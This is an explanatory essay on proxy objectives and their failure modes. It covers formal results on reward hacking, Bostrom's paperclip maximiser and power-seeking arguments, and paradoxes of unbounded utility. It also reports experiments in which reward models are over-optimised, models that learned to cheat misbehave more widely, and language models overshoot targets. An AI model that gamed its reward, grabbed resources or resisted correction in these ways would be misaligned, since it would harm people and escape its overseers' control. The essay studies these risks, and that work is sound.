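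Neth's example satisfies the condition. Happiness cannot exceed about 4.32, so if beauty could fall without limit, total utility would too. If beauty's minimum were −10, maximising happiness would lead to a total utility of about −5.7.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that compactness holds if and only if maximising a proxy that omits at least one feature always lowers true utility to any level we name, provided an omitted feature can fall far enough. Compactness is plausible when each feature adds less utility, or takes more resources to increase, the more of it we already have.

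Neth objects that this doesn't show whether omitted features can fall far enough. If we start with 2 of each feature, compactness holds, yet we still gain from maximising the proxy, because beauty can't fall below 0. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell state the low minimum as a separate requirement, so the example doesn't contradict their theorem. But we can't use the theorem to predict harm from a real proxy unless we know how far the omitted features could fall.

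His other objection is that compactness rules out any utility function with a lower limit. Suppose we replace x + y with 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which ranks all the states in the same order but always lies between 0 and 1. Every feasible state now has a utility above 0, even as beauty falls without limit, so compactness fails. But going from 3 of each feature to 4.25 of happiness and no beauty still makes things worse. This objection seems decisive, because renumbering the states can break the condition without changing their order, which is all the harm depends on.

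Neth proposes two other conditions:

- Minimal Balance: in every feasible state with the highest true utility, at least one omitted feature is above its minimum.
- Actual Balance: some omitted feature is above its minimum in the starting state, and every feasible state where that feature is at its minimum is worse than the starting state.

Since maximising the proxy drives all the omitted features to their minimum, Minimal Balance implies that the final state isn't the best one, and Actual Balance implies that it is worse than the starting state. In Neth's example, Minimal Balance holds wherever we start. Actual Balance holds if we start with 3 of each feature, because no state without beauty has a utility above 4.25. It doesn't hold if we start with 2 of each.

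| Condition | Changes to the utility function that preserve it | What follows from maximising the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Compactness | Positive affine transformations | Utility falls to any level we name, if an omitted feature can fall far enough |
| Actual Balance | Any strictly increasing transformation | The final state is worse than the starting state |
| Minimal Balance | Any change that leaves the same states best | The final state is not the best one |

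So we can define proxy failure, and give a sufficient condition for it, using only a value ordering, which can be incomplete. To apply Actual Balance, someone has to judge that the starting state is better than every state without beauty, but she doesn't have to be able to rank all the other states. A sceptic who denies that value comes in amounts can therefore still object that maximising a proxy has made things worse.

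Actual Balance is very close to the conclusion it supports, so it won't persuade anyone who doubts that losing the omitted feature would be worse than the status quo. That judgement has to come from knowledge of the case. The theorem shows that maximising the proxy for long enough leads to that loss but, as Neth acknowledges, not how long this will take.

Measuring the size of the loss does require a cardinal scale. Neth defines ideal proxy loss as the utility of the best state minus the utility of the state that maximises the proxy, which is 6.64 − 4.25 = 2.39 in his example. If finding and maximising true utility used up 2 units of utility, we would still do better than by maximising the proxy. Actual proxy loss is the utility of the starting state minus the utility of the final state. It is 1.75 if we start with 3 of each feature and −0.25, which is a gain, if we start with 2.

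### Can a proxy agree with true utility about everything?

A stricter test is whether any improvement on the proxy could be a change for the worse, regardless of where a maximiser starts or ends. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy hackable if one policy scores higher on the proxy than another but has lower true utility. (A policy is a rule for what to do in each situation.) Otherwise, the proxy is unhackable.

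They illustrate this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen.

| True value of attic, bedroom, kitchen | Proxy value | Hackable? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes: the attic scores higher than the other two rooms together |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes: the attic and bedroom score higher than the kitchen |

A proxy can therefore omit a room or ignore differences between rooms only if the details it ignores are small enough. In the first row, the robot may leave the kitchen dirty, but it can never raise its score by doing less valuable work.

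The safe cases disappear if the robot can act at random. In the first row, the robot could clean the kitchen, or it could toss a coin and clean the attic on heads and do nothing on tails. Cleaning the kitchen has the higher true value, 1 against 0.5, but the coin toss has the higher proxy value, 0.5 against 0. Skalse and colleagues prove that if all policies are available, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy as true utility does, or if one of the two objectives is constant. Considering only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy doesn't remove the problem.

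When the options include lotteries, a proxy has to get the ratios of differences in utility right as well as the order, because choices between lotteries depend on both. This is also why lotteries are useful for measuring utility. Suppose the true utilities of the library trustees' three plans are 1 for the new branch, 0.7 for the mobile library and 0 for no change, while a proxy ranks them correctly but gives them 1, 0.6 and 0. A 0.65 chance of the branch, with no change otherwise, then scores higher than the mobile library on the proxy but lower on true utility. A lottery like this exists unless the proxy is constant or is a positive affine transformation of true utility.

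When the list of policies is finite, there is always an unhackable proxy that isn't just a copy of true utility. We can find one by gradually changing the true utility function until two policies it ranked differently are tied, and stopping before any pair reverses order.

Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition of hackability is arguably too strict, because it counts a disagreement of any size, even one that no search is likely to find. A proxy used to train a robot to wash dishes would count as hackable because the robot could solve climate change instead, which would score low on the proxy but have high true utility. There is no need to worry that the robot will do this. Their theorem shows that almost every proxy could go wrong, which is a much weaker result than showing that almost every proxy will.

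*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) sets out a less demanding definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, which uses a reference policy and a proxy that is correlated with the true objective under that policy. The proxy is hackable if maximising it gives a worse result on the true objective than the reference policy does. Like Actual Balance, this definition compares the final result with a starting point.

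### How much information does a safe objective need?

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that giving a highly capable AI system a good enough proxy for true utility, even an imperfect one, would take an impractical amount of information about what we want.

In Marklund and colleagues' model, every outcome has a true reward between −1 and 1. A designer gives an agent a proxy reward, and the agent, which has exact information about how the world works, chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. They compare this agent with two others. One has no information about the world or the designer's wishes and is useless but harmless, like an untrained robot that falls over and lies there. The other has information about how the world works but maximises an arbitrary objective, and could rearrange the world in ways disastrous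 for people. Marklund and colleagues set a safety threshold, V, between the expected true rewards of the two comparison agents, and call any result below it catastrophic.

Their Theorem 1 states that to reach the threshold, the proxy must contain at least

D / p

bits of information about the true reward. Here p is the highest chance that a capable agent would have of bringing about any one particular outcome if it tried, averaged over the ways the world might be. The other term is

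D = V log₂(V/W) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − W))

where W is the average true reward from the best arbitrary objective, plus half its standard deviation. D is larger the further the threshold is above W.

They explain the theorem with a simple case in which each outcome is either safe, with a reward of 1, or unsafe, with a reward of 0. Suppose one outcome in 1,000 is safe, and one outcome in a million is attainable. Imagine dividing the outcomes at random into a million groups, only one of which is attainable. The designer doesn't know which one. For the agent to have an even chance of a safe outcome, the proxy must rank a safe outcome first in about half the groups. That takes about 4 bits per group, or about 4 million bits in total.

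Four million bits is only half a megabyte, so the requirement is prohibitive only if safe or attainable outcomes are far rarer than this, as Marklund and colleagues argue they are. They consider a system that writes and runs a company's software, and treat an outcome as the full record of future requests, data and logs. Describing one outcome could take terabytes, and the designer might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

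This argument depends heavily on the assumption that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is good gives no information about any other. Suppose the designer's wishes follow one of 1,024 known rules. Then 10 bits are enough to identify the rule, and the proxy can match the true reward exactly, however many outcomes there are. Human wishes are more complicated, but a single wish can still apply to many outcomes, as when someone who wants a power grid to keep running wants this in billions of possible futures.

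Marklund and colleagues address the problem in a second theorem, which groups similar outcomes into cells. Every outcome in a cell has the same reward, but different cells are still independent. The same formula applies, but p is now the highest chance of reaching any one cell. They argue that p would be no larger than before, because if one outcome in a cell is out of reach, similar outcomes probably are too.

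That step is also open to doubt. Suppose a cell contains 1,000 outcomes, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of being attainable. If they are all attainable or all unattainable together, the chance that the cell contains an attainable outcome is also one in 1,000. If each is attainable independently of the others, that chance rises to 63%, and the information required falls by a factor of more than 600. The true chance is presumably somewhere between these two, and the size of the bound depends on it.

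Theorem 1 also assumes that the set of good outcomes is independent of the set of attainable ones. This is unlikely to be exactly true, because people try to make disasters hard to bring about, for example by locking up dangerous pathogens. In the model, the designer also can't use knowledge of the world when constructing the proxy. If the designer in the simple case knew which group of outcomes would be attainable, 4 bits would be enough instead of 4 million.

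The theorem is strong evidence that a designer can't secure good results from a very capable maximiser by listing good outcomes one at a time. It is much weaker evidence that every practical objective leads to catastrophe, because that depends on how much structure human wishes have and how much of that structure a proxy can capture.

### When a proxy is harmless

A proxy is safe to maximise if it is close to true utility for every feasible option. Suppose the two are on a common scale and never differ by more than 0.1. Then the option with the highest proxy score can be at most 0.2 worse than the best option, since the proxy may overrate the chosen option by 0.1 and underrate the best one by 0.1. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns against confusing a small error on every option with a small error on tested cases, because the error may be much larger for options that only a powerful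 search would find. In the example of the library projects, nearly all the proposals had reasonable scores, but a large search chose one of the few that did not.

When outcomes are certain, maximising a proxy is safe if the proxy never ranks a worse option above a better one and any options tied for the highest score are about equally good. The scores themselves don't have to be close to the true utilities. For example, a library director could safely maximise loans if the only choice were how many copies of popular books to buy and more loans of those books always did readers more good.

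Omitted features do no harm if they don't compete with the proxy for resources, or if their minimum is tolerable. For instance, a library could protect its reading room with a budget that the director can't spend on anything else. If the proxy's errors are random, searching harder keeps finding better options as long as the errors are independent of true utility and have light enough tails.

A poor proxy can also be useful if nobody pursues it too far. In Neth's example, raising happiness from 2 to 4 increased true utility from 4 to 6. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, this is possible however little information a designer can supply. For some proxy and some limited amount of optimisation pressure, the agent does better than one with no information. The proof doesn't show how to find the right amount of pressure for a given proxy.

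## Why is an unbounded count a risky objective?

An unbounded count is an objective equal to the number of items of some kind, with no level at which more stops being better. A library director who maximises loans is pursuing an unbounded count, but the council sets the budget and can replace the director. Philosophers have worried more about a system far more capable than any person maximising a count, usually the number of paperclips in their examples.

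### The paperclip argument

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a superintelligence, an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, need not have humanlike motives. Its only goal could be to make as many paperclips as possible, and it would resist any attempt to change that goal. Bostrom wrote that if programmers gave it such a goal by mistake, it would turn first the earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. He used the example again in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, under the heading "infrastructure profusion". *Superintelligence 12*, an online summary of the chapter, defines this as an AI redirecting most resources to infrastructure at our expense.

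We can set the example out as an argument.

1. By the system's objective, more paperclips are always better.
2. Nothing else counts.
3. More resources, including those that people depend on, would allow the system to make more paperclips.
4. The system is a maximiser, and it is capable enough to take those resources.
5. So it takes them.

People lose out even if the system isn't hostile to them. As in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about omitted features, what people need competes for resources with the one thing being counted.

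Bostrom defends the third premise in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argues that an agent with mature technology could use matter and energy for almost any goal. Such an agent would have reason to continue after using up the resources that were nearby and easy to obtain, because a single self-replicating space probe, once built and launched, could eventually colonise much of the observable universe. He allows exceptions for agents that lack such technology or face equally powerful rivals.

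Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, and thinks the claim predicts behaviour better when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power. But he also proves that we often can't rank an agent's options by how much power they give unless we know its goals. This limit matters less for the paperclip argument, because we know the agent's goal, and making paperclips takes metal and energy.

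Dropping the first premise doesn't obviously avoid the conclusion. Bostrom imagines an agent whose goal is to make just 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use extra resources to keep checking that there are 32 and that they all meet the specification. Suppose its utility is 1 if it has succeeded and 0 if it hasn't. A check that raises its confidence from 99.9% to 99.99% adds only 0.0009 to its expected utility, but if nothing else counts, it has no reason to forgo that gain. So with a limited goal, the danger comes from the second premise. Even a small penalty for using resources would eventually outweigh the gain from another check, but that doesn't settle whether engineers can build systems that reliably stop.

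In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad rejects the second premise as a description of the systems people are likely to build. He accepts that power would help with many goals, but points out that agents usually have more than one goal. Money would help him with many of his goals, he says, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. To show that AI systems would disempower humanity, someone must show that they would find it acceptable to do so to gain power.

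Thorstad also tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model he concedes was far from the best available, on an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. He told it to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. It answered no and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that developers don't have to write every human concern into an objective by hand. It is weaker evidence about what a system would do under strong optimisation pressure, because language models' answers about outcomes don't always match their behaviour.

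Other doubts concern the fourth premise. Some researchers argue that any sufficiently optimised agent will maximise expected utility, because other agents can be led into sure losses and training would eliminate this vulnerability. Tarsney assumes expected-utility maximisation in his own model but is sceptical of this argument for it. Thorstad agrees that artificial agents may not fit the model. These doubts seem reasonable, because people with incomplete preferences can avoid money pumps by keeping track of the options they have turned down.

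Bostrom noted in 2003 that humans may have no single top goal, and he limited part of his reasoning to systems that have one. He still recommended building a superintelligence with an explicit top goal, because it would have no reason to abandon a friendly one. But the same stability would make a mistaken goal hard to correct.

Thorstad's objection and the doubts about maximisers don't refute the paperclip argument's claim about what a single-minded maximiser would do, but they are reasons to think it less likely that anybody will build one. Thorstad's objection also raises the question of how much protection a second goal gives, which depends on how the system trades off the two goals.

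### When the amounts matter

Suppose a system has 100 units of resource to divide between making N paperclips and g units of another good, such as housing. Each unit of resource makes either one paperclip or one unit of the other good.

| Objective | Paperclips | Other good |
|---|---|---|
| N | 100 | 0 |
| 10√N | 100 | 0 |
| 2N + g | 100 | 0 |
| 10√N + g | 25 | 75 |

The first two objectives rank the possible numbers of paperclips in the same order, so they lead to the same choice. When outcomes are certain, a count used as the only objective is dangerous because of how it ranks outcomes, and it can't be made safer by a strictly increasing transformation, which preserves that ranking.

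The cardinal form of the paperclip count matters once the objective includes another good. If the system maximises 10√N + g, where N is the number of paperclips and g is the amount of the other good, the 25th paperclip adds about 1.01 and the 26th about 0.99. Each unit of the other good adds 1, so the system stops making paperclips at 25. If it maximises 2N + g instead, every paperclip adds twice as much as a unit of the other good, and the system never stops making them. Replacing 2N with 10√N keeps the ranking of paperclip totals the same but changes how much of the other good is worth one paperclip.

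A second goal therefore doesn't guarantee a balance, and neither do diminishing returns. If value is 100√N + g, even the hundredth paperclip adds about 5, while a unit of the other good adds 1. The system again makes only paperclips, and it would start on the other good only after 2,500 of them. Thorstad's point that agents have several goals is reassuring only if the other goals have enough weight.

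The amounts also matter for gambles, even if the system values only paperclips. Suppose it can choose between 9,000 paperclips for certain and a one-in-a-million chance of ten billion.

| Utility of N paperclips | Utility of 9,000 for certain | Expected utility of the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| N | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| √N | 94.9 | 0.1 |
| N/(N + 1000) | 0.9 | 0.000001 |

A maximiser with linear utility takes the gamble and almost certainly ends up with nothing. The other two take the 9,000. The maximiser with utility √N would gamble if the prize exceeded nine quadrillion paperclips. The one with utility N/(N + 1000) would not gamble for any prize, because its utility never reaches 1, so a one-in-a-million chance is always worth less than a millionth.

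A utility function like the last one is bounded, meaning that its values all lie between fixed limits. The bound limits how much the system will risk for a small chance of a huge number of paperclips. But N/(N + 1000) still rises with every paperclip, so a system that maximises it alone will turn all 100 units into paperclips.

### The St Petersburg game

Unbounded utility causes trouble well beyond paperclips. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli described the original problem in 1713, and Gabriel Cramer simplified it in 1728. In the modern version, someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads. If that happens on the nth flip, the player wins 2ⁿ dollars. The expected winnings are

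½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

which has no finite total. So someone who maximises expected money should pay any finite fee to play, despite a three-in-four chance of winning $4 or less.

Cramer thought that sensible people value money for its use, and suggested that its value might rise with the square root of the amount. On that assumption, the game is worth only as much as a certain $5.83. Daniel Bernoulli, Nicolaus's cousin, proposed the logarithm instead. But larger prizes bring the problem back, a point that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* credits to Karl Menger in 1934. If the game pays 4ⁿ dollars, for example, the square roots of the prizes are 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the expected utility is infinite again. If utility is bounded, no prizes can make the expected utility infinite, because an average can't exceed the bound.

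The philosopher Richard Jeffrey objected that anyone who offers the game is a liar, since nobody has an indefinitely large bank. If the bank can pay at most 2⁴⁰ dollars, about $1.1 trillion, the game's expected winnings are only $41 rather than infinite. But Alan Hájek and Michael Smithson point out that doubting the offer doesn't remove the paradox. If a player gives any probability above zero to the offer being genuine, the expected utility is still infinite, because any positive probability multiplied by infinity is infinite.

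A paperclip maximiser with linear utility could face this problem even if no one offered it a bet. If it gave some tiny probability to a theory of physics that allowed a process with the same odds and prizes, every option that kept the possibility open would have infinite expected utility. The maximiser could not then choose between those options by comparing their expected utilities.

### Reckless, timid or non-transitive

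*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that the difficulty extends beyond expected utility. In its example, a woman on her deathbed has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on, each time multiplying the years by ten and lowering the probability by 0.1%. After 50,000 swaps, she has a ticket for 10^50,000 years that works with a probability below 1 in 10²¹, and she dies that night.

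Every swap looks like an improvement, but the last ticket looks much worse than the first. Beckstead and Thomas conclude that any theory of the value of uncertain prospects must have at least one of three unattractive features:

- Recklessness: for any payoff, however good, and any probability, however tiny, some finite payoff with that probability is better than the first payoff for certain.
- Timidity: in some cases, no increase in a payoff, however large, can make up for a slight fall in its probability.
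- Non-transitivity: the theory's ranking of prospects isn't transitive.

If we avoid timidity, then in some sequence of swaps like the devil's, each swap improves the prospect. By transitivity, the last ticket is better than the first, which is recklessness.

An agent that maximises expected value is reckless exactly when it places no upper limit on value. Without a limit, some payoff is more than a million times as good as 9,000 paperclips, so a one-in-a-million chance of it is better than a sure 9,000. With a limit, some sure payoff is so close to the limit that a tiny chance of any other payoff, however large, is worth less. A linear count has no upper limit, so an agent that maximises its expected value is reckless.

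Recklessness leads to a version of the St Petersburg game even without expected utility theory. For any payoff x₀, there is a payoff x₁ such that a ½ chance of x₁ is better than x₀ for certain. There is then an x₂ such that a ¼ chance of x₂ is better than x₁ for certain, and so on. Suppose a game gives a ½ chance of x₁, a ¼ chance of x₂, a ⅛ chance of x₃, and so on. The game is at least as good as the ¼ chance of x₂ alone, so it is better than x₁. By the same reasoning, it is better than every other prize it could pay. Somebody who had just played would therefore always swap the prize for another turn, even though one turn at the game can't be better than another.

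Beckstead and Thomas add that a reckless agent prefers any chance of an infinite payoff, however small, to any finite payoff for certain. If some finite payoff is large enough to make a tiny chance worth taking, an infinite payoff makes it worth taking too.

### A lottery that is better than itself

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, derived a contradiction from similar assumptions. His proof doesn't assume a utility function, or even that the ranking of lotteries is complete or transitive. Here is a version for someone who thinks that a coin toss between nothing and three times as many paperclips is always better than keeping the paperclips they have.

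| Prize | Chance of winning it | Replace the prize with a coin toss between |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 and 1 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 0 and 3 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 0 and 9 |
| 9 | 1/16 | 0 and 27 |
| and so on | | |

Each replacement is an improvement, so the new lottery should be better than the old one. But in the new lottery, the chance of winning one paperclip is half of 1/2, or 1/4. The chance of winning three is half of 1/4, or 1/8, and the chance keeps halving with each larger prize. The chance of winning nothing is 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + ... = 1/2. These are the same chances as in the old lottery, so the lottery is better than itself.

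The problem is worse if outcomes can be arbitrarily bad as well as arbitrarily good. Suppose a lottery gives a 1/2 chance of gaining 1, a 1/4 chance of losing 3, a 1/8 chance of gaining 9, a 1/16 chance of losing 27, and so on. If we pair the first outcome with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, each pair has a negative average, so the lottery seems worse than nothing. But if we set aside the first outcome, which is a gain, and pair the second with the third, the fourth with the fifth, and so on, each pair has a positive average, so the lottery seems better than nothing.

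Both arguments assume that we can improve a lottery by improving infinitely many of its parts at once. This assumption is stronger than the independence axiom, which supports only finitely many changes when applied one step at a time. A defender of unbounded utility can therefore accept the axiom and reject the assumption. Jeffrey Sanford Russell and Yoaav Isaacs showed in *Infinite prospects* (2021) that reckless views violate Countable Independence, a principle of this stronger kind.

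They also described a money pump, and *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen, 2022) sets it out in dollars. Suppose someone holds a ticket for a St Petersburg game that pays an extra dollar whatever the outcome.

1. After she learns what she has won, she will be able to pay $100 to swap her winnings for a fresh ticket to the ordinary game. She will do so, because the game is better than any finite prize.
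2. She can foresee this. Before she learns the result, she can pay $50 to keep her own ticket and rule out the later offer.
3. She pays the $50, since her own game is better than the ordinary one and this way she loses less money.

The player has paid for something she could have kept for free by refusing both offers. Her case is harder than Nadia's choice between law and the clarinet, which Nadia's preferences left unsettled. Once the player knows her winnings, she clearly prefers to swap, so she can keep to her plan only by acting against her preferences.

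### Ruling out the troublesome lotteries

Every lottery in these contradictions has infinitely many possible prizes, with values that grow at least as fast as their chances shrink. So one reply is that a theory of choice should rank only lotteries with finite expected utility. This still allows lotteries with no largest prize. For example, if the chance of winning 2ⁿ paperclips is 3/4ⁿ, the expected number of paperclips is 3. Mixing finitely many lotteries with finite expected utility gives another lottery with finite expected utility, so von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms can still hold.

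This helps explain a disagreement about the axioms. According to Kosonen and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, standard axioms for expected utility require a bounded utility function. But in Denti's construction, utilities can rise without limit, because it covers only lotteries with finitely many prizes. If we add the St Petersburg game, continuity fails. Continuity requires some chance of playing to be exactly as good as 9,000 paperclips, but even a one-in-a-million chance is better. If the game stopped after ten billion flips, its expected prize would be at least ten billion paperclips, and a millionth of that is 10,000. A similar calculation works for any chance above zero. So the axioms impose a bound only if they apply to lotteries like the St Petersburg game.

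The restriction removes the contradictions but doesn't prevent recklessness, because the devil's tickets and the gamble on ten billion paperclips both have finite expectations. An agent also may not be able to guarantee that its beliefs satisfy the restriction. A very short description can specify an enormous number, so an agent that gives simpler possibilities higher probabilities may not lower the probabilities as fast as the payoffs rise.

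Kosonen discusses attempts to show that the probabilities should fall fast enough. In Pascal's Mugging, a stranger promises a thousand quadrillion happy days for a small sum of money. Peter Baumann argues that our confidence in the stranger should fall faster than the promised payoff rises. Robin Hanson suggests a reason for this when the promise affects huge numbers of people. Those people can't all control one another's existence, so we should be suspicious of evidence that we hold such a special position. Kosonen notes that this is less convincing if the stranger promises only to prolong one life, because it is less surprising that people have great control over their own future. Baumann's reply seems right about strangers with implausible stories, but it depends on the evidence in each case, and a theory of rational choice should also cover agents with different evidence.

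Others would ignore very small probabilities. The French naturalist Buffon proposed a threshold of 1 in 10,000 in 1777, because a healthy man of 56 disregards a similar chance of dying within a day. But each possible order of a shuffled pack of cards has a probability of about 1 in 8 × 10⁶⁷, and we can't ignore them all. Beckstead and Thomas repair the proposal by ignoring only a prospect's most extreme outcomes, except to break ties. Even then, creating 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability just below the threshold would be no better than creating one life with a probability just above it.

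### The price of a bound

Bounded utility avoids recklessness and all of these contradictions, so it is probably the right choice for money or paperclips. It is much harder to accept for lives, because the millionth life saved doesn't seem to matter less than the first.

Beckstead and Thomas test timid views with a raffle. A ticket has a 0.1 probability of winning, and a win triggers a mechanism that saves 1,000 lives. Suppose we could adjust the mechanism to save 10,000 lives instead, but with a 1% chance of a fault that would reduce the number to 999. That looks like a great improvement. A second adjustment raises the number saved to 100,000, or 998 if there is a fault. After 1,000 adjustments, the mechanism saves 10¹⁰⁰³ lives if it works and none if it fails, so the probability of saving anyone is 0.099. A timid view might hold that no number of lives saved with probability 0.099 is better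 than 1,000 saved with probability 0.1. If so, one of the adjustments made things no better, though it gave the mechanism a 99% chance of saving ten times as many people and at worst would save one person fewer.

Bounds also make the value of helping people depend on how well things have gone elsewhere. Suppose the value of a world with N happy lives is N/(N + 1000), and that we are 70% confident there have been 100,000 happy lives in the past, but there may have been only 1,000.

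| | If the past had 100,000 happy lives (70%) | If the past had 1,000 happy lives (30%) | Expected gain in utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| First plan | 10,000 more happy lives | No change | 0.00062 |
| Second plan | No change | 10 more happy lives | 0.00075 |

One plan can have a higher expected utility than another that is more likely to help and would create a thousand times as many happy lives. Kosonen gives an example of this kind. In another of Kosonen's examples, a coin toss decides between happy lives on heads and headaches on tails. If enough happy lives are already at stake on heads, a bounded view can imply that adding a vast number more isn't worth a second person's headache on tails.

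Unbounded views also can't fully respect the natural principle that events we can't affect, in the past or on distant planets, should make no difference to which option is better. Kosonen's essay *Tiny probabilities of great value* explains an argument by Jeffrey Sanford Russell that involves two planets and two coins. In the first plan, someone flips a dime until it lands heads, and each planet gets 2ⁿ happy lives, where n is the number of flips. In the second plan, a penny first decides which planet gets a single happy life, and the other planet gets 2 × 2ⁿ − 1. The total is 2 × 2ⁿ in both plans, however the coins land, so if only the number of lives matters, the plans are equally good.

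But the plans look different when we consider one planet at a time. Under the first, each planet has a 1/2 chance of 2 lives, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on. Under the second, the same chances bring 1, 3, 7 and so on, always one fewer. If we could judge each planet's prospects separately, the first plan would have to be better. So the principle fails in general. It might still hold when events on the two planets are independent, as Kosonen notes, and that weaker version is enough to create a problem for bounded views.

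Kosonen's main objection concerns bounded views that rank outcomes by total welfare. Suppose 1,000 people can either each have a welfare of 10 for certain or face a single coin toss that gives all of them 30 or all of them 0. If higher expected welfare is better for a person, the toss is better for everyone, because each person's expected welfare is 15 rather than 10. But if society's utility is W/(W + 1000), where W is total welfare, the certain option has an expected utility of 0.91 and the toss only 0.48. Society therefore chooses the option that gives every member a worse prospect, which violates the Pareto principle in Harsanyi's theorem.

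These drawbacks are more serious for a theory of what matters than for a machine's objective. An engineer can bound a paperclip count without claiming that the millionth paperclip is worth less than the first, because the count is only a proxy. But long shots can still be a problem for a bounded maximiser that has nearly reached its limit. In another of Beckstead and Thomas's examples, the people of a utopia are almost certain that their history has been wonderful, so on a bounded view, a modest benefit to everyone alive adds almost nothing to the value of the world. A similar benefit that only a few people would receive, and only if an unlikely conspiracy theory about the past is true, can then have the higher expected value. Bostrom's agent with its 32 paperclips is in a similar position, because it can gain more utility only if it has miscounted, which is very unlikely.

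## Do AI systems given a score or a count behave as the theory predicts?

AI systems sometimes raise a score while the thing it stands for gets worse, much as the theory predicts. But current models differ greatly in how often they cheat on the same tasks, and the most profitable model in a well-known business simulation earned its profit without lying.

### The rise and fall of the gold score

In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI tested how the quality of a language model's answers changes as the answers are optimised more strongly against a reward model. Asking people to judge the answers at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model, which they called the "gold" model, and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its judgements to serve as proxies. They then optimised the language model's answers against a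 proxy and tracked both the proxy's scores and the gold model's.

The researchers optimised for the proxy score in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, they train the language model itself to produce answers with higher proxy scores. With both methods, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

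For best-of-n sampling, the gain in gold score was close to

d(a − bd)

where a and b depend on the proxy, and d measures how far selection has moved the answers from those the language model would normally give. (It is the square root of a standard statistical distance, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for best-of-n sampling is ln n − (n − 1)/n.) The gain peaks when d is a/2b and is back to zero when d is twice that. Suppose, for illustration, that a is 1 and b is 0.25. Choosing the best of 4 answers gains 0.64, the best of 148 gains 1, and the best of 22,000 gains only 0.75. For reinforcement learning, a similar formula fits, with b log d in place of bd.

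The fall rules out the benign case, in which a harder search always finds better answers on average. Gold scores reached higher levels when the proxy was larger or was trained on more comparisons. However, the gold model was also a learned model, so the experiment showed one reward model diverging from another, and people might not have agreed with either.

More recently, researchers have examined whether training on a flawed score also causes harm outside the task. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes an August 2026 Anthropic study in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways. Over-optimisation would then be a bigger problem than the gold score measures, since the harm would not stay within the task.

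### When more stops being better

In other experiments, researchers give a trained model a goal in its instructions and watch what it does. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, tested two small language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, on tasks that call for restraint or balance. Each model did each task ten times, with 100 steps per run. At each step, the model received the rules, its past actions and the rewards they had earned, and replied with one or two whole numbers.

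| Task | Aim | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Renewable resource | Harvest potatoes steadily without running down the stock | GPT-4o mini tended to take too little and Claude 3.5 Haiku too much |
| One target level | Keep a level near its target despite random changes | Both mostly succeeded |
| Two target levels | Do the same for two independent levels | Both drove one level far above its target in some runs |
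| Two goods with diminishing returns | Divide up to 10 units a step between the goods | Both tended to neglect one good |

In the most extreme published run, GPT-4o mini had to keep two levels at 100. It stayed within about 10 of both targets for the first nine steps, then began to overshoot on the second level. From step 31 it raised its consumption by 5 at a time, with a few interruptions, until it reached 325 units per step. That level ended 10,978 above its target. Once the level was too high, each further unit earned a reward of 1 but added 10 to the penalty on that step and on later ones.

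Claude 3.5 Haiku made a similar mistake with the two goods. It began with fairly even splits, but from step 11 it gave all ten units to the first good, and it finished with totals of 1,076 and 154. By the reward formulas, its harvest on the last step earned slightly less than 1, while the penalty for imbalance was 460. Even without the penalties, an equal split would have earned about a third more over the whole run. When Pihlakas and Kuriakose told the models in the instructions that balance was beneficial, the models did better but still sometimes failed.

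Pihlakas and Kuriakose show that this drift happens, but they give no overall failure rates. They chose extracts to illustrate kinds of failure, and they note that in some runs the models succeeded to the end.

The runs look like the paperclip argument in miniature, but they are not cases of proxy failure, because the rewards covered everything that mattered and the models did badly on them. A competent maximiser of the total reward would have stayed near the targets. (The models saw each reward separately and never saw a total, so the instructions left some doubt about how to weigh one against another. But that doubt was there from the start, when the models were doing well.)

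Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest several explanations. The models may fall back on maximising when they are uncertain, or their training may have added up rewards in a way that favours extremes. Long, repetitive tasks may disturb their internal states. The models may also continue the pattern of their own recent answers, which Pihlakas and Kuriakose call self-imitation.

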